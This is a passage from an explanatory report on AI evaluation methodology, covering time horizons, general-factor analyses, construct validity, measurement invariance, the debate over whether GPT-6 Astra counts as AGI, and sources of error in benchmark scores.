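The largest uncertainty is whether the results apply to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, whereas real projects depend on context and on other people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, the time humans took on a task was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded.

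*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap may come from converting index scores to horizons. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat a horizon on test tasks as a forecast of what a system can do at work.

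### Why abilities are becoming harder to measure

By early 2026 the best systems were close to the ceiling of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31. In May it added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

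Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks in November, which made the 27-hour estimate possible, but they conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them, so human performance is a less useful standard. Longer tasks also take more human time to calibrate. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours would become about 270 hours in a year, and four people attempting one task of that length would need more than 1,000 hours in total.

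Many important tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but such tasks are difficult to place on the same scale as coding problems because the result depends on the judges as well as the system.

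### Demand-level scales

An evaluator can judge an item's difficulty from what it requires, instead of inferring it from success rates or how long people take. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each item on every demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more.

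A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which its success rate falls to 50%. For example, a system with an ability of 4 for knowledge and 2.5 for quantitative reasoning would probably fail a problem that needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 quantitative reasoning. A single overall score would not show why the system failed, or distinguish this problem from one that needs level 4 knowledge and level 2 quantitative reasoning.

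Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Demand levels gave better predictions than the text of the items, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. The profiles also show what a benchmark tests. If a benchmark meant to test reasoning also requires a lot of specialised knowledge, a model may score low mainly because it lacks that knowledge.

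The ratings depend on how well the rubrics are written and on the model that applies them. That model may fail to identify what makes a very hard item difficult, or may rate the item as easy because it can produce a clever solution. The step from level 1 to level 2 may also not be the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5. The method's advantage over item response theory is that adding a new model does not change the difficulty of the items.

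### Whether one general factor explains the differences

If models that do well on one task do well on most others, a single number loses little information. Several studies have looked for a general factor of this kind, similar to Spearman's g in people:

- Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in performance.
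- Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing.
- Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the results better than one.

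These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the three factors can be correlated. The first component's share of variance also depends heavily on which models are in the sample, so a figure such as 85% describes a particular set of models. Suppose ten tests each measure the same general ability plus a different, unrelated skill with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 across the models, any two tests have a correlation of 0.9 and the first component accounts for 91% of the variance. Among leading models of similar ability, general ability might have a variance of only 0.25. Any two of the same tests would then have a correlation of 0.2, and the first component would account for 28% of the variance.

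A common objection is that the factor only reflects model size. Larger models trained with more computation tend to be better at everything, so test scores can correlate even if the skills they measure have nothing else in common. If two skills each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of training computation and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That correlation would disappear among models trained with the same amount of computation.

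*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found evidence for this objection in the OpenLLM Leaderboard. The dominant factor in an ordinary factor analysis appeared to be a proxy for model size. It disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately, and that model also fitted the data better.

Model size explains only part of the general factor. In Ilić's study, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which corresponds to about 24% of the factor's variance. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of scale, since two models of the same size can have very different amounts of training. Ho and colleagues looked at training computation instead. They estimate that with computation held constant, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), roughly half of the total improvement they observed.

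Like more computation, better algorithms and data could improve many unrelated skills at once and so produce a general factor. The evidence supports using one number as a rough summary of how models differ, but it does not show that a single ability explains a model's performance on all the tasks.

### Interval and ratio scales

The type of scale also affects what people can conclude from a number. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as much as 10, whereas 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

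Item response theory measures ability on an interval scale if its formula is correct. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. The scale is not a ratio scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60 only because Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande.

Even the interval property depends on the choice of scale. If we replace each capability C with x = e^C and each difficulty D with y = e^D, the formula for a slope of 1 becomes x / (x + y). Every prediction stays the same, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. We therefore cannot tell from the benchmark scores whether progress is linear or exponential.

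Claims that progress has doubled in speed have the same weakness, because they assume that a unit near the top of the scale represents as much capability as one near the bottom. The order of the models doesn't depend on this assumption.

Time is measured on a ratio scale, but that does not make the time horizon a ratio scale of ability. A system with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found means that equal ratios of time can represent very different gains in ability.

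### Items that nobody has solved

Difficulty estimated from test-takers has another limit. If every system fails an item, a higher estimate of its difficulty always fits the data better, so the estimate has no upper bound. Suppose the strongest system has an ability of 3 and fails an item in ten independent attempts. With a slope of 1, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 26%, which means the item's difficulty is at least 4.05, but it could be 5 or 50. Difficulty measured by how long people take has the same limit, because nobody can time a task that no one has completed.

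This matters most for systems that surpass people, because the items needed to tell such systems apart have no established difficulty. A rubric can still assign a demand level to an unsolved item, but no one has yet checked that rating against successes and failures. C-test ONE measures difficulty in bits, which Hernández-Orallo describes as a ratio scale. It avoids the problem by starting from a known solution, so it cannot set the difficulty of an open research problem.

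## Validity: whether a high score shows general intelligence

A common scale can show that one system is more capable than another, but not what the capability is. People usually want to use a score to draw conclusions about a construct, which is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports those conclusions.

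### The steps from a score to a claim

Suppose a model solves 95% of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. To conclude that it would solve about 95% of similar problems, we have to assume that the set is a fair sample and that the model has not seen the answers. To conclude that it is good at grade-school maths, we also have to assume that the problems cover the subject. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, also describes it as a way to probe informal reasoning. To conclude that the model is good at informal reasoning, we need still more support, because it could fail a problem through a slip in arithmetic or solve one by recognising the wording.

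In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning. Even its validity as a maths test is partly in doubt, since models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

One kind of evidence that can support such an argument is coverage, meaning that the tasks include all the important parts of the construct. WinoGrande, the test that fixes the zero point of the Epoch index, is supposed to measure common sense, but it does so only through ambiguous pronouns. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives an example from the test WinoGrande is based on. A council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to work out who feared it. Resolving such pronouns is a small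 part of common sense, which is only part of general intelligence.

Scores on tests of the same construct should also correlate. Kearns compared thousands of language models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier models. Two of the groups require keeping track of the properties of listed objects, and their scores have a rank correlation of 0.93.

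A test should correlate less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same construct. In the same data, scores for understanding sports and for working out who is telling the truth have a correlation of only 0.11. If a maths test correlated as strongly with history quizzes as with other maths tests, its scores would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks rather than of mathematical ability in particular.

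General intelligence is hard to separate from other mental abilities, because it is supposed to help with almost every mental task. A test of it should instead separate it from other things that raise scores, such as familiarity with the format and word associations. A model could solve Roitblat's example because "feared" tends to appear near "councilmen" in its training text, without understanding why a council would refuse a permit.

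Finally, a score should predict performance on tasks outside the test. This is probably the most important evidence of validity for a test of general intelligence, since a claim that a system is generally intelligent is mainly about tasks that nobody has yet given it.

### The review of 445 articles

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often the designers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that did not present a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. For each article, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the article's claims.

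| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used convenience sampling for at least some tasks | 39.3% |
| Used random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
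| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a definition that researchers widely accept.

Convenience sampling means using whatever tasks are easily available. It was the only method in 12.3% of the articles, and another 27.0% combined it with others. Bean and colleagues give the example of taking questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a user's request.

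The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and measure any separate parts of it separately.
2. Remove or control for other demands, such as a strict answer format. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format, which can be difficult in itself.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the benchmark is about.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and what has changed.
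5. Check for contamination and keep some tasks private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for the reason the test intends.
8. Explain why the tasks and scoring support the claim.

The percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. In a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential. But small differences in the percentages wouldn't change the main finding that nearly every article had a weakness somewhere in the argument from its tasks to its claims.

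### Measuring construct validity with a statistical model

Kearns tried to make part of this argument quantitative, with a model that estimates abilities from many scores at once. The data were the results of 4,395 open language models on the 19 groups of tasks. In the proposed "structured capabilities model", each ability depends partly on the size of the language model:

C = w × ln n + e

Here C is an ability, n is the model's size in parameters, w is how quickly the ability grows with size, and e is the part that size does not explain. Each score depends on five such abilities through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. The statistical model also allows for errors specific to one group of tasks, such as those caused by confusing instructions.

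The three largest abilities are plausible. One matters most for simple tasks such as counting objects, another for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third, which appears mainly in the largest language models, for tracking several changes in a row. But Kearns interpreted the abilities this way after seeing the results, so these interpretations still need testing on new data.

Kearns tested the model's predictions by leaving out one group of tasks at a time and estimating the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted group to estimate how much each ability mattered there, and had the model predict the top 20%. This is demanding because the model must predict better results than any in its training data.

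| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Observational scaling laws also estimate abilities from scores, but they don't allow for errors specific to one test. Kearns's model clearly improves on size alone, doing better on all 19 groups. Its advantage over observational scaling laws could be chance (p = 0.64). It did better than them on 12 of the 19 groups, and a result at least that good would occur about 18% of the time if each group were a coin toss. One group, which involves working out when someone was free to do something, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

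The results are also weaker evidence against a general factor in language models than they seem. In the structured model, the factor that Kearns identified as a proxy for size splits into several abilities. It splits in almost the same way in a version that has the S-shaped curve but leaves out size, so the curve may be causing the split.

Even a clear success would have established only part of construct validity. All the tasks are multiple-choice questions from one collection, and many are contrived. The model can show that some scores reflect a shared ability, but it can't show that this ability is what people mean by reasoning or that it would help someone do their job.

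### Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in machines

Hendrycks and colleagues use material from human intelligence tests to check whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people. Roitblat calls such tests "wholly inappropriate" for machines because they were designed to measure how much human intelligence a person has, on the assumption that the person has some. A large vocabulary is evidence of intelligence in a child, who has to pick up words from experience, but a language model's vocabulary depends on choices its designers made. Roitblat also cites the College Board's estimate that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by 115 points. Language models have trained on far more practice material than anyone could study in that time.

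Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a test to a new group of people, for example in translation. They look for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

where X is the score, θ (theta) is the ability and g is the group. The groups can still differ in average ability.

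In a simple version, a score equals τ + λθ plus random error. The baseline τ (tau) is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading λ (lambda) is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Psychologists usually check invariance in three stages:

- The same tests should depend on the same abilities in both groups. Otherwise there is no common ability to compare.
- The loadings should be equal, so that a ten-point gap represents the same difference in ability in each group.
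- The baselines should be equal, so that a member of one group can be compared with a member of the other.

Suppose people with ability θ score 40 + 10θ on a vocabulary test, while language models with the same ability score 70 + 10θ because they have read so much. The scores can be used to compare people with each other or models with each other, but not people with models. A person who scores 90 has an ability of 5, while a model with the same score has an ability of only 2.

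Some indirect evidence suggests that language models fail even the first check. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmark scores by the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and could not get an acceptable fit. However, the scores came from ordinary AI benchmarks, and scores from human intelligence tests might fit better.

It is also unclear what would count as a representative sample of language models. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. Invariance checks can detect a test that is unusually easy for one group compared with the other tests, but even with a perfect sample they can miss a boost to every test score. If training added 30 points to a model's score on every test in the example above, the results would look exactly like three extra units of ability.

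None of this matters much if the claim is only about the tasks tested. A model that reliably solves new calculus problems can solve calculus problems, however it does so. An ability profile can therefore be a valid list of what a system can do without being a valid measure of the abilities behind human performance. A claim of general intelligence needs something closer to such a measure, because it also covers tasks that are not on the list.

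### Block's machine with a stored answer for everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a typed conversation test of any fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers write out a sensible reply to everything a judge might type, then a reply to everything the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block thought this machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If so, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and no test of behaviour can guarantee that a system is intelligent.

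Tests of learning have the same problem. The table could also contain a suitable response to every possible lesson, so the machine would seem to learn during the conversation.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the judge has only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the table needs about 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that passes a long and varied test must therefore be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. This doesn't refute Block's point about what intelligence is, which needs only a machine that could exist in principle. But it makes such a machine much less of a problem for examiners, who only have to test real systems.

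One can also accept that the machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition allows this, since it depends only on the rewards an agent earns. But Chollet's formula gives the machine a score of zero, because the table contains the complete solution before the test begins and leaves nothing to generalise. An examiner would need to know what was in the machine at the start to calculate that score.

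Smaller versions of Block's machine are possible. Roitblat suggests that a developer could generate large numbers of ARC-style puzzles and pay people to label the transformation in each one. A model trained on the labels might then solve new puzzles by recognising the pattern, even though the labellers did the abstract reasoning. Roitblat concludes that success on a benchmark can never show how a system succeeded, and so cannot establish that the system has general intelligence.

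This is logically correct, but evidence can favour one explanation without proving it. Suppose a system that has memorised the published items gets 95% of those right and only 10% of new ones, while a general problem-solver gets 90% of both. Both systems are about equally likely to answer a published item correctly, so a correct answer there barely helps us distinguish them. But the general problem-solver is nine times as likely to answer a new item correctly, and 729 times as likely to answer three new items correctly if the answers are independent.

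A third system might have a special method for this type of item and get 85% of new ones right. The general problem-solver is then only 1.2 times as likely as this system to get three new items right. It would take many more items of the same type to tell the two apart, so the examiner needs different types of task. A private test set therefore protects against memorisation but does much less to show generality.

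Examiners can also look at how a system works. ARC Prize studied the notes and programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a setup that allowed it to run code. In one maze game, it started with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. A system that was only looking up stored solutions would not need to do this. The notes provide evidence that a score can't, although they are an incomplete record of the model's reasoning and don't show how much it already knew about such games.

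### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He was similarly vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

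Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and had sold the chips used to train Astra. These financial ties are a reason to want independent evidence for Huang's claim, but they don't show that it is false.

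Huang gave no definition of AGI. AGI Society found that Brockman gave none either, but according to The Next Web, he was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. That description doesn't specify which tasks count, which humans to compare with, or how to tell whether a system qualifies.

AGI Society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain, and Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models. Astra can probably do what its predecessors could, but those results don't test Astra itself. The society also notes that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence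 have never been tested directly on Astra.

The available scores are high in some areas and much lower in others:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

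These scores show considerable breadth, but they neither prove nor refute the claim of AGI. Without human baselines, we can't tell whether 41.4% on a hard benchmark is better than most people would do. All six benchmarks also consist of work on a computer, so they don't cover physical tasks, and none covers learning over several months.

AGI Society warns against giving one model credit for another's work. A few days after the launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The result counts against Roitblat's claim that current models cannot solve problems that need a new insight, but it is much weaker evidence about what Astra can do.

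ARC-AGI-3 gave the most direct evidence of learning, because its games are unfamiliar. Even so, ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an AGI, and had warned when it launched the test that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no randomness, unlike most problems outside the test. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are a specific part of AGI. He added that there may never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence in question is general.

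Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also depended heavily on the harness. To support the broader claim, someone would have to use scores like these to predict Astra's performance on very different tasks and check the predictions.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had made a more general objection before Astra came out, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply in *Nature*. He argued that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

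Marcus also pointed to ten tasks from a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who is more optimistic about progress, made the bet at odds of 10 to 1. Completing at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality:

- Follow the plot of a new film and summarise it accurately
- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
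- Write short biographies without inventing facts
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- Convert any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

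The list covers much more than ARC-AGI-3 does, and most of the tasks resemble things people actually do. Astra has produced evidence on at least two of them by learning the ARC games and helping to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither result is enough to establish that Astra can do the task, since the ARC games are much simpler than most video games and the Navier–Stokes proof is a single case.

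Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold strengthens this objection, because a system that did everything on the list except the three prize-level tasks would complete seven and fall one short, although it could do more than almost any single person. Passing would still be good evidence of generality, but failing would be little evidence that a system lacks the breadth of an ordinary human.

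### What follows under each definition

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, "AGI has arrived" has no clear meaning. Universal intelligence is a matter of degree, with no pass mark, and nobody can compute Astra's score or say which reference machine to use. Astra's results on the games and benchmarks suggest that it does well in more environments than earlier models did, but those tests sample only a tiny part of the range the definition covers.

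The case is strongest under ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning any skill a human can, just as efficiently. With the more favourable harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is good evidence that it learns small, rule-based games at least as efficiently as people, if we count only actions. It does not show that Astra can learn any skill that efficiently, such as driving or managing a difficult client. Applying Chollet's original definition would also require knowing how much Astra's training prepared it for the games, which nobody has measured.

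To meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would need full marks on all ten abilities. GPT-5's main obstacle was long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts as a user would expect. Burnell and colleagues could accept this, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the scratchpad as a workaround. The same model could therefore meet the memory requirement under one profile and fail it under the other.

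Under Gubrud's original definition, an artificial general intelligence can take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation. A system could score perfectly on every benchmark in the table above without being tested on most of these operations, such as running a mine or flying an aeroplane.

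## Reliability: whether the same system would get the same score again

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 private games with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Some variation between scores comes from chance, which an evaluator can estimate and reduce with more testing. The rest comes from choices about how to run the test, and repeating the test in the same way doesn't reduce it.

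### True scores and error

Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor g, also laid the foundations of classical test theory in the early twentieth century. Its basic model is

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions under equivalent conditions. It is "true" only in this sense, since an exam with mistakes in its answer key also has true scores.

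The errors average zero and don't correlate with the true scores, so the two variances add up. For a group of test-takers, reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)]

If the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and scores from two sittings of the test would correlate at 0.8. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same test has a reliability of 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. A benchmark that can separate weak models from strong ones can therefore still be nearly useless for ranking the leaders.

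### Splitting the error by source

Classical theory puts all error into one term and leaves "equivalent conditions" undefined. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the error by source. A benchmark score has at least six:

- **Items.** Another sample of games might suit the system better or worse.
- **Runs.** The same system may solve a game today and fail it tomorrow.
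- **Prompt wording.** Two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers.
- **Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting for how much they think before answering.
- **Grader.** Another judge might mark the same essay differently.
- **Harness.** Other software might give the model a better or worse memory of what it has done.

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the claim. If a report gives a score "at high reasoning effort", effort contributes no error, but the score applies only to that setting. If the claim is about the model in general, differences between settings make any one score less certain.

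For a test with n items, r runs of each item, p prompts, g graders and h harnesses, a simple version of the formula is

SE² = σ²(items)/n + σ²(runs)/(n × r) + σ²(prompts)/p + σ²(graders)/g + σ²(harnesses)/h

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the average over all the conditions the claim covers. Each σ (sigma) is the standard deviation due to one source. In an invented example with 55 games, one prompt, one harness and no human or AI grader, the contributions are:

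| Source | Standard deviation in points | Variance with one run per game | Variance with ten runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 30 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Runs | 18 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Prompt wording | 3 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Harness | 15 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| **Total** | | **256.3** | **251.0** |
| **Standard error** | | **16.0 points** | **15.8 points** |

Ten times as much testing hardly improves the result, because the harness supplies most of the variance and the evaluator has tried only one.

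Adding more questions doesn't correct for grading errors. If a judge fails 10% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, a system that is right 70% of the time scores 64.5% on average, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 73%. ARC-AGI-3 needs no judge, because the game records each completed level. But according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, if a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. A run that stops for technical reasons can therefore lower a score just as a lack of ability would.

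### The standard error of a benchmark score

The sampling error is the easiest part to calculate. With n independent items, it is

SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the item scores. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

If we assume that Astra's scores on the 55 games have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is 0.35/√55, or 0.047. The 95% interval is then about 9 points either way, so a score of 62.7% is compatible with a long-run average of 53% to 72%. The true standard deviation could be higher, but scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.627 can't have one above about 0.48, which would widen the interval to 13 points either way.

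Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, halving it takes four times as many games. An interval of 3 points either way would take about 520. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a 2025 preview contest with only three hidden games, where the top two entries scored 12.58% and 6.71%. Even if each entry's scores had a standard deviation of just 10 points across games, each average would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is about as large as the gap between them.

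The formula understates the uncertainty near the top of the scale. When a system gets almost full marks on every game, s is close to zero and the interval nearly disappears, although the system could still fail the next game. A system that completes all 55 games in a random sample could, at 95% confidence, still fail up to about one in 19 new games.

All these intervals apply to scores on new games of the same kind. If the claim covers only the 55 games tested, the choice of games adds no error, and only variation between runs remains.

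### Clustered items and paired comparisons

Items often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage. A system that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten separate questions. With m items in each group and a correlation of ρ (rho) between items in the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If an exam has 500 questions, ten to a passage, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score is 3.7 times what it would be if the questions were independent. For a system that gets 70% right, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points instead of 2.0, the same as on an exam with 135 independent questions.

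The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game are an extreme case of dependence between items, because a system that can't finish level 3 never reaches level 4. The safe unit of analysis is therefore the whole game. With six levels in each of 55 games and a standard deviation of 0.35, treating all 330 levels as independent would give an interval of less than 4 points either way, which is too narrow.

Comparing two systems on the same games has the opposite effect, because a hard game tends to lower both scores and much of the luck cancels out. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

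SE(difference) = s × √[2(1 − r)/n]

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, 7.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra. If the two models had played separate samples of 55 games, the interval for the difference would be about 13 points either way, and the improvement could easily be chance. When both models play the same games, the interval depends on how strongly their scores on each game are correlated. A correlation of 0.8 narrows it to 6 points either way, which makes the improvement fairly clear. A correlation of 0.5 narrows it only to 9 points, so the improvement could still be chance. Readers need both models' scores for each game to calculate the correlation.

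### Evidence on repeated runs and prompt wording

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI told Fortune most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. That figure combines all three sources. METR's results for GPT-5 can roughly separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the longer tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

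If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of the variance in its results is between tasks and one third is between runs. The consequences for an evaluator's budget are:

| Test design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, six runs each | 180 | 7.8 points |
| 60 tasks, one run each | 60 | 6.5 points |

When new tasks are available, they are therefore a better use of computation than more runs. But a few repeated runs are still needed to measure how much scores vary between runs.

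*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had the same code and tools but differed in one prompt instruction, which encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice about the task. Rodionov ran the comparison with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

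The instruction raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores in all four configurations, by 1.37 to 7.29 points. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths, it raised scores in seven of eight comparisons, with changes from −0.20 to +5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the changes were small; some scores rose and others fell.

An effect of 7 points is almost as large as the 9-point margin for sampling 55 games, and an ordinary error bar doesn't include it. The better scores also came with higher token use, so the effect isn't purely one of wording, and Rodionov can't separate the effect of better use of information from that of more thinking.

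Rodionov also tested having a script restart the game after the agent lost. This gave the agent no new information, since it already knew the convention for restarting, but it closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and one designed for ARC-AGI-3. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to follow a routine it had been told about, rather than that it couldn't understand the game.

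### Error in the human baseline

The ARC-AGI-3 scoring rule squares the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the system's, which roughly doubles the percentage effect of a small error in the baseline. A baseline can also depend on very few people. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that only four or five people completed, where the third-fastest person sets the baseline.

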